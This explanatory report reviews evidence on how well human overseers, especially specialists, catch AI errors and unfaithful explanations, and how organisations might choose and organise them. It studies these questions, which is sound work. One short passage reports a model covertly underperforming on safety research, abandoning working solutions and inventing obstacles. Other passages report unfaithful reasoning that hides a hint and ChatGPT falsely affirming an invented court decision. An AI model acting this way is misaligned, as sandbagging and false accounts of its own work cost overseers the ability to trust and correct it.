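Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, gave 286 people tweets to classify as offensive or harmless, with help from one of three systems. Some participants saw the four words that had most influenced the system, others saw four random words, and others saw none. When the system was right 76% of the time, trust was 2.6 with no words, 2.6 with the influential words and 2.2 with random words. When the system was right 97% of the time, trust was the same with influential and random words.

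The random words were nonsensical as well as unfaithful, so readers who noticed them may have spotted the nonsense rather than the unfaithfulness. More surprisingly, when the 97% system was wrong, people changed a right answer to match it 36% of the time if they saw the words that had really influenced it, 17% with random words and 6% with none. The system's real reason for a mistake could easily also be convincing, such as a swear word in a friendly joke. But each person had only about one chance to make this error, there were around 32 people in each group, and the effect didn't appear with the 76% system.

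*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested unfaithful explanations that were at least fairly plausible. Its 80 participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions from a supposed AI system that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw a reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written using a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. People switched to wrong predictions no more often with these reasons (7% of the time) than without them (9%). Those who saw the reasons reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people answered the questions about trust.

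The most useful result is that no participant remarked on reasons that cited information the system didn't have. The researchers had told participants that the system knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, yet some reasons cited the singer's "emotive delivery" or the tempo. Participants could have found this sign of unfaithfulness without any knowledge of music, by comparing the reasons with the system's inputs. A radiologist could likewise reject a rationale that cited a cough when the system had received only the film. The same check wouldn't help if the rationale cited a shadow on the film, because the system could have used it.

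In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, participants rated explanations of how systems had classified hate speech, and couldn't reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Their trust was 96% to 98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a step in a model's reasoning depends on. They took the reasoning two models had written while solving school mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model continue from there. They counted a later sentence as dependent on the removed one if its meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees were then shown a later sentence and asked which of four earlier ones it depended on. Participants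 were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%.

The problems were easy enough for all of these people to solve, so in effect everyone had the domain knowledge, but it wasn't enough to identify which sentences mattered. People with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and others 30%, and familiarity with AI reasoning made no difference. Taking longer didn't help either. This supports the prediction that specialists would be no better than other people at recognizing a faithful rationale when its content is sound.

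However, some of the questions were about odd details of wording. In one, a runner does three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters". The right choice was an earlier phrase, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing it made the model begin a different sentence. An overseer needs to know instead whether the answer depended on the facts in the rationale, which people might judge better. Scores also differed between models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so some models' reasoning may be easier to follow than others'.

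### What a convincing explanation is worth

An overseer who can't check faithfulness can still ask whether the explanation is plausible, and use that as evidence about the answer. How good this evidence is depends on how often wrong answers come with plausible explanations:

share of passing answers that are right = (right answers that pass) ÷ (right answers that pass + wrong answers that pass)

Suppose a system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and a radiologist finds the explanation plausible for 95% of the right answers.

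| Per 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong | Wrong answers pass 20% of the time | Wrong answers pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 20 | 90 |
| All answers that pass | 875 | 945 |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 97.7% | 90.5% |

If wrong answers usually come with poor reasons, a plausible explanation is evidence that the answer is right, and only one in 44 of the answers that pass her check is wrong. If the system can write a good reason for almost anything, about one in ten is wrong. She already knew that the system was right 90% of the time, so in that case her check has added almost no information.

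A specialist may have good grounds for expecting wrong answers to come with poor reasons. A trainee who misreads a film will often give a reason that exposes the mistake, and a radiologist would learn to rely on this over years of supervising trainees. But a language model trained on thousands of textbook explanations might produce a sound reason for either diagnosis. If the radiologist is 97.7% confident in a diagnosis when she should be 90.5% confident, she may skip a second look at the film. A novice who knows that she can't judge the reasons wouldn't be overconfident for this reason.

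The specialist might even conclude that the system has improved. If its explanations become more fluent, so that 90% of wrong answers pass instead of 20%, she will find 945 of 1,000 explanations plausible instead of 875. If she still believes that only 20% of wrong answers pass, 945 passes would imply that the system is wrong on only about seven X-rays in 1,000.

Measured acceptance rates suggest that real cases lie between the two columns. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed 25% to 80% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, depending on the format. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew the answer to an exam problem still accepted 28.6% of wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. But readers also used other information, including the images and their own view of the problem, so they would probably accept more wrong answers if they checked the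 explanation alone.

### How much unfaithfulness error-catching removes

A specialist who can't recognize unfaithful explanations will still reject many of them if they tend to accompany wrong answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, counted how often this happens in a public collection of written reasoning from four language models, which human annotators had labeled as faithful or unfaithful:

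| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Of the 340 unfaithful texts, 233 (69%) led to wrong answers. An overseer whose domain expertise let her reject every wrong answer would therefore remove all 233 without checking faithfulness. She would miss the other 107, which would make up 14% of everything she accepted.

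The 69% depends on how often the models were wrong, which was 39% of the time. Suppose instead that a system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and the shares in the last column stay the same. It would then give about 45 unfaithful explanations with wrong answers and 122 with right ones, so catching every error would remove only 27% of the unfaithful explanations. As systems become more accurate, a larger share of the unfaithful explanations come with right answers, where a specialist's ability to spot errors doesn't help. The shares in the last column may well change as models improve, so the 27% is only an illustration.

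The labels also depend on what annotators could see. The collection comes from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), whose criteria for unfaithfulness include logical inconsistencies and abrupt jumps in the reasoning. These faults are easier to find when the answer is wrong. Angdembay and colleagues describe a small model that chose option E for a mathematics problem. After a hint pointing to the right answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. An annotator would probably miss this. If many cases are like this one, the figure of 107 is too low.

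In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) seem to find the reverse pattern. They asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical facts behind each answer. They then removed one fact at a time from the question and asked again. Removing a cited fact changed the answer only 23.3% of the time overall, with rates of 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. This suggests that the stated reasons were less faithful when the answer was right.

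A more ordinary explanation is that a model can use a fact and still reach the same answer without it. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray, removing any one of them still leaves a clear case of pneumonia. When a model's confidence is low, almost any change can change its answer. Bolla and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because removing facts changed the answer less often when the model answered consistently on repeated attempts. Angdembay and colleagues found that a similar test, which removes steps from the written reasoning, did worse than guessing at identifying the texts that people had labeled unfaithful. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step.

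So the removal test probably measures how secure an answer was more than whether its reasons were faithful. Doctors still have grounds for caution, because symptoms were among the least influential facts, and removing a cited symptom changed the answer only 19.2% of the time. When a model cites a cough as a reason to suspect pneumonia, a doctor shouldn't assume that its answer would have been different without the cough.

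Automated checks may help most with the cases that specialists are likely to miss. Angdembay and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how unfaithful each text seemed. It scored 0.830 among right answers and 0.679 among wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. But these scores measure how well it matched the judgments of people who had read the same texts, so it may miss the same cases they do, including a fluent derivation that conceals a hint.

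## What deployed systems and incidents show

In nearly all of the experiments on overseers, the answers had no real consequences, though the screening of proposals for social ventures was an exception. Records from deployed systems show what professionals do when a mistake could harm a child, a client or a patient. But these records are messier than experiments, and they rarely show how non-experts would have handled the same outputs.

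### Wrong risk scores at a child abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the county is to place a child outside the home or receive another report about the child. When the placement score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

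Some of the scores were wrong because the tool's database queries sometimes returned zero for information the county held. A family with a long history could therefore look like one with none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners ordered an investigation in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, but in only about 30% of the others. They did less well with false alarms, investigating 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, since screeners ordered one in about 45% of all cases.

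Later investigations suggest that the screeners were often right to override low scores. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's account and access to the county's records, which showed the family's history correctly. The share of highest-risk cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, so screeners did pay attention to it. But they could assess a family without evaluating the tool, and a screener who ignored the score and read the records would have corrected many of the same errors.

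*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the screeners did not know about it. For about two and a half years, they apparently corrected individual errors without learning that a single fault was causing many of them. A radiologist could similarly reject many of a system's wrong diagnoses without learning that it was responding to the token in the corner of the film.

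The tool gave no reasons for its scores, so this record can't show what effect explanations have. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led screeners to trust the summary and stop opening the records. If the tool had written "no previous reports on this family", the explanation would have been faithful, because the tool had used that figure, and a screener could have found the error by checking the records. A rationale that cited true facts about the family that had played no part in the score would have been much harder to catch.

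Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalyzed the data in a paper with the same main title, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. Screeners still appeared to correct for scores that were too low, but they also showed a slight tendency to go along with mistaken flags. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, though the estimate is so imprecise that chance could explain it. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that the fault was not random. A false zero changes a score only if the correct number is not zero, so the fault probably affected families with longer histories most. Screeners might have investigated those families more often regardless of the score.

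Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 cases before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards, with 16 who had started later and 49 temporary workers. The less experienced screeners generally followed the scores more closely, while the senior ones ordered more investigations at the same score. Cheng and Chouldechova couldn't determine whose decisions were better, because they had no reliable record of which children were at risk. With only 11 senior screeners, they could also have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

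De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners could override the tool because they had learned the job without it, and they wondered whether newer staff would do the same. As far as the data behind this null result show, newer staff also overrode the tool.

A randomized trial in another county provides better evidence that professionals can use such scores well. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave teams of about five child protection workers a similar score for some families but not others. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to facts it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family. The trial compared having a score with having none, so it shows that the tool helped overall,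 but not how often the teams resisted a wrong score.

### Invented citations in court

Some lawyers have filed citations that an AI system invented, even though they could have looked up the court decisions to check that they existed, which usually takes a few minutes.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had practiced for about 30 years, used ChatGPT to research a brief, which then cited several decisions that did not exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it replied that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge ordered Schwartz's side to produce copies. They filed texts that ChatGPT had written. In 2023 the judge called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish" and fined Schwartz,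 a colleague and their firm $5,000.

Schwartz had the training to see that the analysis made no sense, and he knew how lawyers normally verify a citation, but he did not apply what he knew. The airline pilots made the same mistake when they shut down an engine on evidence they themselves called insufficient. Schwartz asked the system to confirm its own output. An overseer does something similar when she reads a system's rationale and accepts the answer without looking at the evidence.

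A lawyer could plausibly plead ignorance of the problem in 2023. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a more recent case in which the judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these cases, told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. A sound legal position can therefore come with invented citations, just as a correct diagnosis can come with a false reason.

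Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129. Over that period, more people used AI, and judges and opposing lawyers learned to look for invented citations, so the seventeenfold increase doesn't mean that lawyers became that much more careless.

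Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Some of those parties were representing themselves, so the total also isn't a count of failures by experts. The total leaves out invented citations that no court noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing.

Nobody can calculate how often lawyers miss invented citations without knowing how many they catch. For example, if lawyers had filed 2,000 briefs with invented citations, they would have caught the problem in 98% of affected drafts if AI tools had produced 100,000 of them, but in only half if the tools had produced 4,000. There must have been many to catch, because even specialized legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering give false or unsupported output 17% to 33% of the time, according to research cited in UNC Law Library's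 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Lawyers' failures are also unusually likely to be discovered, because the other side has a good reason to look up every citation. A radiologist has no opponent who rereads her films, so a similar list for radiology would probably be much shorter even if radiologists checked less.

These cases are good evidence that experts sometimes skip an easy check, but much weaker evidence about whether experts can detect an unfaithful rationale. Looking up a citation can show that the cited decision does not exist, but it cannot show what led the system to its conclusion.

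Specialists can also face poor work that checking a database would not reveal. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company said staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which could look like ordinary research difficulties.

### Detection rates after working with AI

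Organizations that rely on expertise as a safeguard need to know whether experts keep their skills after years of working with AI. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using an AI system in late 2021. The system marked suspected growths on the screen, but the centers switched it on only on certain days. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in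 about 39 more of the later patients.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. However, the study included no beginners, so it can't show whether experts are affected more or less than beginners.

It is also uncertain whether the AI caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The two groups of patients also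 differed, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later colonoscopies that did use AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. Something other than AI, such as workload, may have lowered detection in both groups. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less vigilant in every examination, with the AI making up for only part of the loss.

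Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who expects the system to mark growths may search less thoroughly, even when it is off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a published reply that doctors may redirect their attention to tasks the system doesn't do, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues responded that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer.

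A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
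|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but the trial doesn't rule out a loss like the one in Poland, because its margin of error for these six doctors runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The situations also differed, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which fits a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

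The patient is affected the same way whether the doctor has forgotten how to find an adenoma or has stopped looking carefully. In either case, a test of unaided skill that an overseer passed before the system was introduced could overstate how well she will catch the system's mistakes a year later. The effect would probably be greatest for omission errors. These are inferences, because neither colonoscopy study measured how often doctors accepted wrong outputs or used written reasons.

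The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but once it was removed, they did about as well as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. But if the result holds, a beginner who performs well with AI may still lack the skill to oversee it, and a hospital that looks only at assisted results would not notice.

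### Which cases reach the record

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use accidents with cars, aircraft and weapons systems to argue that even the most experienced users can rely too much on automation. A few well-documented accidents are enough to establish that, but because collections of incidents contain only failures, they can't show whether experienced users do it more or less often than others.

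Accident databases omit lapses that did no harm, as well as successful interventions, such as a driver taking the wheel in time. In 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls. Nobody was hurt, so no accident database would include his lapse.

Experts also appear often in these records because organizations give them most of the work. If lawyers write nearly all the briefs in a court, they will probably file most of the invented citations there, even if they check far more carefully than people without legal training would.

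The Allegheny study largely avoids this problem because it compared displayed and correct scores across the hotline's ordinary cases, not just those that ended in tragedy. But it may still have made experienced screeners look worse than they were. Supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave experienced screeners the more complex cases. The tool's average scores were similar for senior screeners' cases (13.3) and junior screeners' cases (13.0), so adjusting for the score would not correct for this difference in complexity.

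An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an experienced screener and a new one each see 100 wrong scores. Complex cases account for 80 of the wrong scores the experienced screener sees and 20 of those the new one sees.

| Share of wrong scores followed | Experienced screener | New screener |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 10% | 20% |
| Complex cases | 40% | 60% |
| All 100 cases | 34% | 28% |

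The experienced screener is better at both kinds of case, but she follows more wrong scores overall because most of her cases are complex. A county that compared only the totals would conclude that experience had made her easier to mislead.

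## Choosing and organising human overseers

An organization that wants a person to oversee an AI system has to decide whom to appoint, what the overseer sees and in what order, and who checks what the overseer can't judge. Lawmakers and regulators have already settled a few of these questions, and they rely heavily on competent people reading a system's output carefully.

### What the rules assume

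The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on organizations that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems in fields such as employment and education. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

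Neither article defines competence or requires anyone to measure it, so an employer could presumably comply by appointing a senior person whose skill nobody has tested. Awareness is hard to measure too, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily address such requirements. Even real awareness may do little, since Skitka's students doubted their aid and still followed most of its wrong prompts.

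These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU has postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more directly on explanations. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance replaced a 2022 version in January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). One condition is that the software doesn't analyze medical images, so a system that analyzes X-rays is a device however good its explanations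 are.

Another condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by describing the inputs in plain language, explaining how they built and validated the algorithm, and stating what is known and unknown about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

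An unfaithful rationale probably does not permit such a review. Suppose software reads a patient's records and recommends an extra ultrasound because of the clinic's name, but cites dense breast tissue and a family history of cancer. The clinician can confirm both facts and decide whether they justify an ultrasound. She would then have reviewed a good argument for the recommendation without reviewing what produced it.

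One of the FDA's examples favors the stricter meaning of "basis". Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition, partly because the clinician can't find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". She couldn't learn them from an unfaithful rationale either. However, the agency's recommendations for meeting the condition don't include a test of whether the stated variables are the influential ones. A developer could sincerely believe that untested rationales made its software qualify.

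### Choosing by performance

The table shows how much evidence supports each of the main choices. "Tested" means an experiment compared people with and without the arrangement, "inferred" means the choice follows from results on something else, and "untested" means it rests on argument alone.

| Choice | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Unfaithful reasons for right answers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Select people by performance on planted errors | Inferred | Untested |
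| Record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer | Tested, mostly favorable | Untested |
| Withhold rationales | Tested, mixed results | Not possible this way |
| Train people on real failures | Tested, but mainly for its effect on checking | Untested |
| Hold people accountable for accuracy | Tested, mixed results | Untested |
| Show the system's confidence in each case | Tested, mixed results | Untested |
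| Add a tester who changes the inputs | Not its main purpose | Inferred |

Many of the trials appear in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review by Romeo and Conti (2025) of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They left out conference proceedings and preprints, and they acknowledge that their search terms missed several relevant studies. The review is more useful as a guide to individual experiments than as a tally of the evidence.

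An organization can choose overseers by planting errors, which means deliberately mixing wrong outputs with right ones to see who catches them. The case for this method rests on studies that measured skill. In an experiment by Kücking and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds with AI advice. Those who had diagnosed better at the start, or who had specific training in wound care, agreed with fewer wrong recommendations. Age made no significant difference. These results are evidence for tested skill and relevant training, although Romeo and Conti cite them as the clearest evidence that professional experience protects people. Nobody seems to have compared overseers chosen by planted errors with those chosen by seniority.

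Even a test with 20 planted errors would help in choosing between candidates. If one candidate accepts 20% of wrong outputs and another accepts 40%, the weaker candidate will do at least as well on this test only about one time in nine. If the weaker candidate accepts 30% instead, this happens nearly three times in ten, so a longer test is needed when candidates are close in ability.

The test should also include correct outputs, since a candidate who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should include problems the system failed to flag, too. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Matzen and colleagues in which people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than dismissing a false alarm.

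The main drawback is that specialists must spend time preparing the cases and taking the test. Invented errors may be too easy to spot, so the system's own past mistakes are probably better material. Planting errors in live work would be more realistic still, but someone must remove each one before it affects a patient. The organisation should also repeat the test without AI help from time to time, because people may become worse at detecting errors after working with AI.

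A short course on AI is not an adequate substitute for domain expertise. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with 9,000 people, those who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, and those who knew a moderate amount tended to rely on it too much. Only the most knowledgeable relied on it about as much as they should. The experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show that a course would cause over-reliance. But it gives no reason to treat a little AI training as a qualification.

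### Answering first

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to have overseers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues, whose experiment Romeo and Conti describe, gave 199 people AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some saw the advice with a simple explanation or a statement of uncertainty, while others had to decide first, ask for the advice, or wait for it. The second group followed wrong advice less often, and the two groups did about equally well when the advice was right.

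People disliked the more demanding versions and trusted them less. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the overseers who need the most help might benefit least.

Agudo and colleagues found a similar effect when people judged whether a defendant was guilty. People who saw the AI's assessment before making their own judgement agreed more often with wrong assessments. The researchers propose that the person should make the primary decision and use the AI as a second opinion.

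Cabitza and colleagues studied 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists (work also reviewed by Romeo and Conti). Showing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but made the doctors more likely to adopt its mistakes. When doctors answered first, some clung to their initial judgment after the AI disagreed. If the AI agreed, they could become too trusting later. Xu and colleagues found that final accuracy was about the same in either order.

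The choice therefore depends on what the organization wants from the overseer. If her job is to catch the system's errors and she can do the task well alone, she should answer before seeing the system's answer. If the system is much better than she is, answering first may protect a few of her right answers but make her miss many useful corrections. In that case, the organization should ask whether she can oversee the system at all.

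A brief note of the evidence would be more useful than a verdict alone. If a radiologist writes "lungs clear" before the system reports a shadow, she can compare her note with its rationale, and she may be less likely to do as the pilots did and "remember" a sign she never saw. No trial has tested this with rationales.

Recording an answer won't help much if an overseer then accepts the output without looking again. Romeo and Conti conclude that the best intervention is to get people to verify outputs actively, and that explanations alone often fail to prevent automation bias. Their main support is an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. People who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling people that the system could make mistakes led them to check more.

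People who check more may make more accurate decisions partly because they are more conscientious. Someone who opens every page of a dashboard may also reason more carefully about what is on it. More checking also isn't always necessary. In the same experiment, people checked less when the dashboard combined everything into a single score, but their decisions were no worse.

Checking also takes time, which managers often hope AI will save. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 people, the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for their final decision. Having more time to study the problem before seeing the suggestion made them rely more on their own judgment. If a hospital asks a radiologist to verify each output but doesn't reduce her quota of films, she may sign off on outputs without checking them.

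### Withholding the rationale

Some experts may do better if they see only the system's answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, primary care physicians were most accurate when they saw only the prediction, though the advantage over seeing written reasons could easily have been due to chance.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and with a language model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer resisted its advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. When the model was right, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the correct one 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one.

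A citation therefore raised accuracy by 43 points when the model was right and the physician wrong, and lowered it by 57 points when the physician was right and the model wrong. On these figures, it raises overall accuracy only if the first kind of case is at least a third more common than the second.

The researchers appear to have had physicians rate whether the advice had support, rather than adding citations at random. If so, some of the 57-point difference may come from the questions, because a wrong answer that a real source seems to support is probably more tempting to begin with. Still, a source that clinicians can look up is the kind of basis the FDA wants them to have, and physicians in this study who had one gave up most of their right answers.

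Rationales have also helped people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
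| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These percentages imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people who saw its explanations did better than the AI alone. Without those explanations, they would have accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study also did best with step-by-step rationales.

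An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, but to check a claim that cites a clinical study, she has to find and read the study. This suggests showing an overseer the AI's rationale when she can check each step against material in front of her, and withholding it at first when she can't. This rule is inferred from a few very different experiments, so an organization should test it on its own cases before relying on it.

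Such a trial can find large effects but not small ones. If a rationale raised a specialist's acceptance of wrong outputs from 20% to 25%, the trial would need about 1,100 wrong outputs with the rationale and 1,100 without to have a good chance of detecting the increase. No single radiologist could supply that many, so the organization would have to pool results across its staff. About a dozen wrong outputs in each condition would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one for citations.

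If specialists never see the rationale, they lose clues to mistakes that it would have faithfully reported, such as the system taking a skin fold for a shadow. Withholding it permanently also makes it harder to meet rules that require people to be able to interpret or review an output. A reasonable compromise is to show the rationale only after the specialist has recorded her own judgment and compared it with the system's answer alone. Nobody seems to have tested that exact sequence with specialists.

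### Training, accountability and confidence

Letting people experience an aid's failures during training seems to work better than warning them that it can fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced the aid's failures during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, but still not all of it. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the training prevented wrong decisions.

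The order of training cases matters too. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors. Those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. People with domain expertise were especially sensitive to this order. Starting training with several dramatic failures could therefore lead a specialist to reject good advice afterwards.

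A radiologist could practise detecting unfaithful rationales by guessing whether the system used the shadow or the metal token, then seeing the result of an experiment. This method is untested. It might teach her which shortcuts to suspect, but it could also give her false confidence that she can spot unfaithfulness by reading.

The evidence on accountability seems mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in the 1998 experiment with airline pilots, imposing accountability made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, stressing people's responsibility didn't lead them to check more.

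Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. That is too strong, because their review covers only work published since 2015 and so omits the favorable experiment with students. The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people have to answer for. Reminding a professional that she is responsible gives her no new information, but she may make particular decisions differently if she expects to have to justify their accuracy.

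Accountability for one kind of error can increase another. Kim and colleagues found that legal worries push some radiologists to follow up marked spots they doubt, and a hospital that reviews only missed diagnoses would add to that pressure. Hospitals should also count how often radiologists accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, and avoid rewarding speed alone.

Showing the system's confidence in each case lets an overseer focus on the doubtful ones. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with a decision aid. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its current confidence. The pilots who saw its current confidence had fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and more often reversed a response that wasn't working.

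The LSAT results were less encouraging. Showing a probability raised recovery from wrong predictions by 7.5 points but lowered agreement with right ones by the same amount, so overall accuracy fell slightly. People may simply have trusted the system less, whether it was right or wrong.

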